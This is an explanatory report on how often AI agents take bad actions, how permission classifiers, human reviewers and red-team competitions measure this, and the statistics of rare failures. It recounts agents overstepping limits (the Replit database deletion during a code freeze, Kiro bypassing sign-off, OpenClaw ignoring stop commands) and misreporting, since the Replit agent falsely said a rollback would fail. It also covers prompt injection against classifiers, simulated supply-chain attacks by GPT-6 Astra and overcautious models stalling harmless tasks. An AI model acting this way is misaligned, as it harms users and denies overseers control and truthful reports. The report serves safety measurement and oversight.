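# How often AI systems fail and how often oversight misses it: independent adversarial testing and the measurement of human intervention

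## What has to go wrong before a bad AI output takes effect?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages, changing files or spending money. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent takes the action itself. The companies that build and use agents therefore check the commands an agent proposes before they take effect. An oversight layer is any person or software that can block an action before or while it takes effect.

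A bad action is one that would cause harm and that neither the user nor the deploying organisation authorised. An agent carries it out when no oversight layer stops it in time. How often that happens depends on how often agents produce bad actions and how often each layer fails to stop them, so estimating the risk requires estimating both.

### From proposal to effect

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic has published how its checks fit together. In the original arrangement, the user must approve an action through a permission prompt before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a permission classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions, makes most of these decisions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions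 on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026, unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise.

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase that nobody needed any more. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

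Auto mode first checks such a command against fixed rules. These allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier text. A deletion on a shared server fits neither rule, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade it. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and it reviews the command again with step-by-step reasoning only if the first pass flags it. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

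When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user hears about blocked commands, but a command that the classifier wrongly allows will run, and a user who isn't watching can respond only afterwards.

How much that chance helps depends on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible, and work in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as reversible. This sorting is rough, because deleting a database may put a company out of business but is only an inconvenience if there is an intact backup.

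### The chain as a formula

Up to the moment of execution, the steps multiply:

Expected bad actions executed = number of actions × base rate × P(software misses) × P(person misses, given that software missed)

"Expected" means the average over many periods of the same kind. The number of actions comes from logs. The base rate, which is the share of all actions in ordinary use that are bad, is much harder to measure. It depends on both the agent and its operational profile, meaning the tasks and inputs the agent meets in actual use and how often it meets each. The same model will presumably make more harmful deletions when it administers databases than when it summarises reports. P(software misses) is the miss rate of the software layer, the share of bad actions that it lets through.

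An invented example illustrates the last factor. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a month and 1 in 1,000 is bad, which makes 100 bad actions. Eighty are blatant and twenty look like ordinary work. The classifier stops all the blatant ones and ten of the subtle ones, so it misses 10% of the bad actions. A person then reviews what the classifier let through. Reviewers at this company miss 80% of subtle bad actions, so eight of the remaining ten are carried out.

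Suppose the company had tested its reviewers separately, on all 100 bad actions. They would miss 10% of the blatant ones (8) and 80% of the subtle ones (16), for an overall miss rate of 24%. Multiplying the two separately measured rates would predict 100 × 0.10 × 0.24 = 2.4 executed bad actions, less than a third of the real figure. The prediction is too low because the classifier had already removed everything that was easy for a person to spot. The last factor therefore has to be conditional, meaning the person's miss rate on the bad actions that the classifier let through. The tendency of two layers to miss the same bad actions is called dependence between layers. The layers could also tend to miss different actions, if the person has information the software lacks, such as whose job is running on a shared machine.

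A layer's miss rate means little without its false-block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops, because a layer that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. If the invented classifier stopped 1% of harmless actions, it would make 999 mistaken blocks a month alongside its 90 correct ones.

The formula also treats a software block as final. If the software instead sends a flagged action to a person who can approve it, as Claude Code sometimes does, the formula needs a separate term for the bad actions people approve at that step.

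### Why an agent proposes a bad action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. In one case an agent hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials.
- An honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance when the agent treats a shared resource as a test copy.
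- Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a file, web page or other content that the agent reads, and these redirect it from the user's task.
- A misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it.

The rate of bad actions and the rate at which checks miss them both depend on the cause. An attacker can keep rewriting a hidden instruction until one version gets past the classifier, and a misaligned model could in principle also favour actions that the checks tend to miss. Mistakes aren't designed to evade checks, so a miss rate measured on mistakes may be far too low for attacks. The base rate of injected actions also depends on how much hostile content reaches the agent.

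### How a person fails to intervene

The last factor in the formula lumps together at least five different events, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, nobody asks the person. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In that mode, the probability that a person misses a bad action is close to 1, however careful they are. An AI agent can also bypass an approval that an organisation requires. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions in December 2025, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally needed for production changes. The agent deleted and recreated an environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline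 for about 13 hours.

A person who does get an approval prompt may click through it without taking in the command. Or they may see that the command deletes something and approve it anyway because they believe the deletion is part of the task or will affect only test data. A log records the same click in both cases. A more prominent warning might help a reviewer who missed the deletion, but it does little for one who saw it and was mistaken about it.

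Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because if one prompt in a thousand were bad, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Experiments that deliberately show people dangerous commands provide better evidence, and in Anthropic's own experiments, testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

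Sometimes the person sees the problem but has no time to act. Wang and colleagues cite a Cursor coding agent that deleted the production database of a company named PocketOS, including backups, in roughly nine seconds. A stop command can also fail even when it is given in time. Staff at an Australian telecommunications firm tried to halt a bot that was dispatching technicians in error, but it kept dispatching them.

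In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that timely intervention depends on three other conditions: users need to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In their view, a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

### Two documented failures

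In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a freeze on all code and actions and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported based on his posts. It ran the commands without asking him, and he learned of the deletion once it was complete.

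The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. It did work, and he got the data back, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduced. Had he believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generated it when Lemkin asked for reasons, and the same system had just misinformed him about the rollback.

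Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation puts the production data out of the agent's reach and does not rely on anyone to catch a bad command.

The other case, from February 2026, involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, who had connected an agent named OpenClaw to her email. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began clearing the inbox. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 PM she asked what was going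 on, at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that" and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", while the commands kept running. She ran to her computer. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

Two of the five failures happened here in sequence. The agent did not ask because it no longer had the instruction to ask, and then the stop commands had no effect. Yue noticed quickly and judged correctly, so a more attentive user would not have done any better.

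Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, also argues from the same incidents that users authorise whole tasks while software checks single operations. A series of operations that each look acceptable can therefore add up to an outcome that nobody authorised. The formula above has the same weakness because it counts actions one at a time.

### Which controls users lacked

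Wang and colleagues searched two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 in which the failure arose between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 failure modes. Their broad definition of an agent includes systems such as chatbots and voice assistants, where the user takes part in each step. These systems account for 453 of the incidents, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. Six of the modes bear directly on oversight, and one incident can fall under several.

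| Failure mode | Incidents (of 695) | Of these, system took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| User cannot tell what the system is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| Failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 |
| Attempted stop or handover to a person does not restore control | 42 | 17 |
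| Nobody can undo the action or put the outcome right | 42 | 20 |

Users in these incidents could easily hand over authority but had few ways to set limits beforehand, stop the system while it ran, or reverse what it had done. Where a limit existed, it was often the removal of the whole feature, as when the design company Figma switched off a tool that kept reproducing Apple's Weather app. People who regained control tended to do so from outside the product. Yue killed processes on her computer, and police in Germany entered a man's flat to unplug a voice assistant that was blasting music at 2 am. Prohibitions typed into a prompt worked poorly, consistent with the Replit and OpenClaw cases. Such a prohibition is only more text for the model to process and does not block a command from running.

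### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

None of the counts in the table is a rate, because the two repositories do not record how often AI systems were used without trouble, such as when someone gave an agent access to a large inbox and nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues also warn that their numbers describe the public record, which may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and which rarely includes failures that organisations caught internally. Their search also missed some incidents in the repositories. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 qualified, which would scale up to roughly 230 missed incidents.

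Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, runs into a similar difficulty. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and that can be reason enough to fix it. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the bad action they were looking for, but this rate depends on which attacks they chose to try. Anthropic warns of this in its own results, noting that outside testers built their attacks to find where the classifier fails, so the miss rate on those attacks is not the miss rate on real traffic. A rate used in the formula has to come from a sample that resembles the operational profile or can be reweighted to match it.

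Ordinary trials can go wrong in the same way. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called her error a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it followed her instruction to wait, and then gave it the real one. Her trial was good evidence about small inboxes, but the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and more trials on the small one would probably never have revealed the failure.

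## How do adversarial tests estimate how often a system produces bad actions?

Summer Yue's trial on a toy inbox tested a single scenario. Systematic tests use dozens of scenarios and run each one repeatedly, often with an attacker trying to make the agent fail. They estimate how likely an agent is to take a bad action in a given kind of situation, which is only one factor in the base rate.

### The steps of a test

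*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios.

1. The testers define a harm that they can check. A user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and the harm is that the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.
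2. They build the scenario, which here consists of an earlier conversation, an inbox and a marketing email with a blank where attackers can write what they like.
3. Attackers fill in the blank and the agent runs, many times over.
4. The testers judge each outcome. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and an AI model scores how well the agent's reply conceals it.
5. They divide the successful attacks by the attempts, which gives the attack success rate.

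When an agent can run real commands, the testers also have to contain it. In *CodeIPI*, a test from the UK AI Security Institute, the agent works in a container that has no network connection and holds fake secrets planted by the testers. An agent that follows an injected instruction therefore can't do damage outside the container. Ten of the 45 samples contain no injection, so the testers can also count false alarms.

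The definition of harm greatly affects the result. In the Gray Swan competition, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent also concealed what it had done. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the concealment standard, so its published rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%. About 24% of its harmful actions met the standard, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The formula needs the higher figures, because a deleted file is gone whether or not the agent reports deleting it. Concealment affects whether a person notices afterwards.

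### Rates per attempt, per scenario and per budget

The attack success rate described so far is a rate per attempt. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and it can be much higher. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The rate per attempt suits an attacker who gets one chance, such as somebody who hides an instruction on a web page that the agent will read once, while the rate per scenario is the better guide when an attacker can keep trying.

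Since the rate per scenario grows with the number of attempts, testers often fix a budget of k attempts and report how often the attacker succeeds at least once within it. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Real results often fall well short of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula would then predict a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. (For Opus 5 it was 2.0%.)

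The likely reason is that 3.1% averages scenarios of very different difficulty. Extra attempts add little where an attack nearly always or almost never works, so putting an average p into the formula overstates the risk whenever p varies between scenarios. Applying the formula to each scenario and then averaging the results avoids this error. Even then, the formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, and an attacker who does learn will succeed more often than it predicts.

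The same gap is larger in an older test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. With 25 attempts the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula would give almost exactly 100%, so nearly every attempt at some tasks must have failed. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, both because of this variation and because a harmless email and a ransom demand should not count equally.

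The estimated rate also depends on which attacks the denominator includes. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%, four times as high.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation of July 2026

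Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default relies partly on a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company attacked two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused an irreversible action outside a test that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

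| | With automated permission checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The top left cell covers Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each in auto mode. The Codex figures are for its Auto-review and Full Access modes. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly every attempt, so the result of zero successes in 720 attempts mostly reflects their resistance. It is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, which had almost no attacks left to stop. The result is also compatible with a true rate somewhat above zero.

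The 5.83% for Auto-review is 42 successes in 720 attempts, ten at each of 72 scenarios. The successes could come from as few as five scenarios, if the attack worked all ten times in four of them and twice in the fifth, or from as many as 42, if it worked once in each. With five, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario would have broken 7% of the scenarios, and OpenAI could look for fixes to five specific weaknesses. With 42, the attacker would have broken 58%, and the weakness would be spread across many scenarios. Anthropic reports that the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools return text, which suggests that the successes were somewhat concentrated, but it does not give results by scenario.

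Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, published the results, and makes one of the two products. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own software, so the evaluation did not include the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a user. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might score differently.

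The most important limit is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those in the results. Because the attacks were not tuned to any of the tested models, the comparison between the two companies is fairer, but it also means that nobody in this evaluation looked for the particular weaknesses of Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

### How far rates move when attackers adapt

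In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces for testing agents. This version of the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested the attacks on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that they had not been written for.

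Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and neither percentage describes a current model. But both measurements tested the same model, and only the attackers' effort changed, which raised the measured rate sevenfold.

Public competitions are one way to get that effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every type of target behaviour. Gray Swan put the attack success rates against individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%. When the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, a single attempt broke the models on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attempts broke most models on nearly all of them.

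Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor to that competition, which had 464 participants and tested 13 newer models. CAISI took part in the analysis. Its earlier tests had exposed the problem that models learn to resist a fixed set of attacks while real attackers move on to new ones, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as an answer. Success rates in the newer competition ran from 0.5% to 8.5%. The scenarios, the models and the definition of success all changed between the two competitions, so the difference in ranges is not evidence of a trend. A more informative result is that successes on each model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of ways to break any of the models when the contest ended.

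In the newer competition, Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to see how well they carried over from one to another. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus 4.5. A test that reuses attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

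Opus 4.7 was presumably a hard target as well, so the Trajectory Labs attacks were probably good ones, but they don't show what a determined attacker could do to the newer Claude models. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed in August 2026 to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. This is one researcher's claim about one attack, and neither the 80% nor the zero from the 72 scenarios estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. If the claim is right, though, the zero does not extend to attacks designed for the product.

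Attackers may also be able to build up to a harmful request over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the network and security company Cisco, found that models rank differently when attackers can send several messages instead of one. A buyer who chose a model by the success rate of single-message attacks could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Bad actions that nobody prompts

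None of these tests covers an agent that takes bad actions without an attacker's involvement, as in the Replit and OpenClaw cases. To study that, testers leave out the attacker and choose situations in which an agent might misjudge what the user wants.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions that left something out. They built 69 tasks from software operations, including deleting stale branches, the job from Anthropic's incident log. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state what the user wants done, which object they mean and how far a mistake would spread. Everything else stays the same. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent touched the wrong object or did more than the task required.

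When the agents acted, they overstepped in this sense in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. In many runs they did not act, often because they asked a question instead, so they overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. Vagueness about the target reduced accuracy the most. When the instruction named a unique object, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct, compared with 9% when it said something like "the old one". The agents acted about as often when a mistake would hit a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Two of the three models were small (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini), so stronger models might do better.

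Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for failures instead of sampling them. Their software takes an ordinary computer task, identifies a harm that could plausibly result, and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. It keeps rewording based on what the agent does, while keeping the instruction realistic and harmless. In one example, a user asks for an account with limited access to a machine, and the agent enables password logins for the whole system. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the search found a harmful outcome from up to 72.5% of its starting points. This figure resembles a rate per scenario within a budget of attempts, with a search program in place of the attacker. It shows that harmless wordings with bad results are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often users write them.

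In a third design, the instruction is clear and the danger lies in facts the agent finds while working. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on routine requests such as booking a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another that the client is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, which in this example puts the water at 32 °C. General-purpose models from the open-weight and "flagship" groups, which include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, with lower rates for models that reasoned step by step first. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol completed it in at most 3.6% of runs.

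Results on the harmless twin tasks show that part of this caution was inactivity. Three of the five configurations of the Claude and GPT models finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless tasks. One GPT-6.1-sol configuration made the harmful booking in just 0.2% of runs, but it ran out of steps in 93% of them. With a lower reasoning setting, the same model finished 84% of the harmless tasks and had a harm rate of 3.6%, which is much better for anyone who needs the bookings made. A rate of bad actions should therefore be reported with a completion rate, just as a miss rate should be reported with a false-block rate.

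Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found more serious behaviour. Socket, a software security company, reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

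Simulated targets are safer in such tests. When AISI gave agents real internet access in other evaluations, some of them attacked real targets, as Willison notes in his comments on AISI's incident report. AISI also disables the classifiers that developers use to screen for cyberattacks. Its tests therefore show what a model attempts without screening, as a base rate should, rather than what would happen to users of the released product.

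In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket argues that the independent findings undercut this more favourable picture. The two sets of results can both be correct if the tests put Astra in different situations. In that case, Astra's rate of unprompted bad actions depends on the tasks it is given, and so does whether it is safer than Sol.

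### Errors by automated judges

With hundreds of thousands of runs to score, testers often have an AI model judge the outcomes, and its mistakes distort the rate. Let p be the true share of runs with a bad action, m the share of those that the judge overlooks, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly counts as bad. Then:

Measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose m is 10% and f is 1%. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 0.5%, the measured rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Almost all the runs are then harmless, and false alarms on them outnumber the bad actions detected, so judge error matters most for the systems that perform best.

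Testers can estimate m and f by checking a sample by hand, then calculate p as (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f). At low rates, a small error in f can change this estimate substantially. In the example, putting f at 1.2% instead of 1% would cut the corrected estimate from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 2,500 harmless runs checked by hand. Having people review every run that the judge flags as bad usually takes less work, but it does not recover the bad runs that the judge missed.

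The direction of the errors can also depend on who has reason to appeal. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge made the first decision and human experts settled appeals. Participants had reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejected a successful attack, but not when it wrongly accepted a failed one. That would tend to push the measured rate up, though Zou and colleagues do not say by how much.

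Ji and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem for their main results by reading outcomes from logs and changes to the system. Ji and colleagues used an AI judge only to sort the runs in which the agent did not act, and a person who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 85. The errors were unevenly distributed, and of the 20 runs that the judge labelled as refusals, the person classified six as questions to the user. Fixed rules can also be wrong, because they allow only one correct action per task and may penalise a defensible alternative.

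### From a test rate to a rate in ordinary use

Estimating how often prompt injection causes bad actions also requires knowing how often an agent encounters an attack. Suppose a company's agents read a million outside documents a month and an injection succeeds 5.83% of the time. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection, the company should expect about six hijacked actions a month, but if only one in a million does, it should expect about one every year and a half. The test result would be the same in both cases because the test doesn't measure how common injections are.

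Real attacks will also differ from the tester's. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as upper bounds for one-turn attacks of this kind and warn against using them to measure security in deployment. But a criminal who finds an attack that works will send the same text to thousands of agents, rather than keep trying different attacks that mostly fail. A company might therefore see no hijacked actions for months and then a great many in a day.

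For unprompted mistakes, testers can reweight the results if they know the operational profile. The tests by Ji and colleagues give equal weight to four degrees of vagueness about the target, and agents overstepped in about 57% of the runs in which they acted. Suppose that at some company the target is unique in 95% of such cases and as vague as possible in the other 5%. The expected share falls to about 35%. That is still far too high to be a rate for ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues built every task around a documented incident, security flaw or hazardous tool behaviour, and reweighting can't add the routine tasks they left out.

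## What can be said about failures too rare to observe?

On routine tasks, an agent may complete hundreds of test runs without a bad action. Its true rate of bad actions is probably above zero, but with no failures to count, a tester can only work out how high the rate might plausibly be.

### What zero failures prove

If an agent takes a bad action with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a rate of 1% would get through 100 trials 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are no reason to rule out 1%. It would get through 300 trials only 5% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, and they call the highest remaining rate the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

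Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is accurate enough once n is above about 30. It applies only when no failures were observed. With one failure in n trials the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

A tester who always follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate lies below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

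### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode succeeded. With n = 720, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.42%. But the attacks were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and with n = 72 the bound is 4.1%. The right bound depends on what the reader wants to know.

The lower figure is a fair upper bound on the average success rate of these attacks in these 72 scenarios, provided that separate runs of a scenario are independent. The bound holds even if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. For a given average, uneven rates make it less likely that no attacks succeed, so the true bound is if anything lower.

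Most readers will also care about other scenarios. Suppose the attack always works in 4% of the scenarios the company might have written and never works in the rest. A random selection of 72 would include none of the vulnerable scenarios about 5% of the time. In that case, running each of the 72 a thousand times would not help, because the attack never works in any of them. Results from the same scenario tend to be similar, which statisticians call clustering, so ten runs of one scenario are less informative than one run of each of ten scenarios.

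Real clustering is rarely this extreme. A standard adjustment divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 720 runs count as 720 independent runs if ρ is 0, as 72 if it is 1, and as about 131 if it is 0.5, which gives a bound of 2.3%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because the estimate depends on whether successes cluster in the same scenarios. The cautious choice is therefore the bound for ρ = 1, which is 4.1% and which no pattern of clustering can raise.

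Even the 4.1% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios resemble a random sample of the ones that matter. Whether they do is a matter of judgement, because testers write scenarios deliberately and have no complete list to sample from. For a fixed number of runs, testers can tighten the bound by writing more scenarios and repeating each one less. With 720 scenarios run once each, the bound for new scenarios would also have been 0.42%.

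### Small samples with some failures

A failure rate estimated from a small sample is imprecise even when the sample includes a few failures. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real dangerous actions and reports a miss rate of 17%, or about nine misses. The 95% Wilson interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and it does not account for any difference between those 52 actions and the ones the classifier will evaluate in future.

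Narrowing the margin to about three percentage points either way would take around 600 such actions. They are hard to collect because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it. If one action in 10,000 were bad, finding 600 bad ones would mean searching about six million actions. A better-behaved agent would produce bad actions less often, so measuring how well the checks on it work would take longer.

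### Three million clean trials

If one in a million actions is bad, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a month would see about one bad action a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials in a row without a failure.

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with safety-critical software, some of which had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their earlier paper on the subject. Three billion hours of failure-free running would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research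 Center, that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which project the future failure rate from the failures seen as testers find and fix faults, require excessive testing.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its highest safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

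The three million trials must be independent draws from the situations that the agent will meet in use. Because of clustering, three million clean runs of the same 72 scenarios would still leave an upper bound of 4.1% on the failure rate in new scenarios. Gray Swan's competitions attracted a large number of attempts, but producing three million independent draws is much harder than paying for the computing time.

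If the agent fails on trial two million and the developer corrects the fault, the count of trials strictly speaking starts again, because the corrected agent is a different system and the correction may have introduced new faults. The count also restarts whenever a developer replaces the model, which currently happens every few months.

### What prior evidence can add

Prior evidence can shorten a test, but only if it is already strong. Suppose an expert is 90% sure, before any testing, that an agent fails once in a million trials, and otherwise expects it to fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the expert can be 99.4% sure of the lower rate, because the worse agent would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all. If the alternative is instead one failure in 100,000, the same 3,000 trials raise the expert's confidence from 90% to just 90.2%, because either agent would almost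 certainly have passed. Testing can rule out high failure rates fairly quickly, but nearly all the confidence that a rate is one in a million rather than one in 100,000 has to come from other evidence.

For a simple program, evidence about failures too rare to observe might come from a mathematical proof or from inspection of the design. Nobody can currently offer comparable evidence about what a large language model will do. Conventional software often lacks it too. Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software in the most critical roles usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it meets its requirements.

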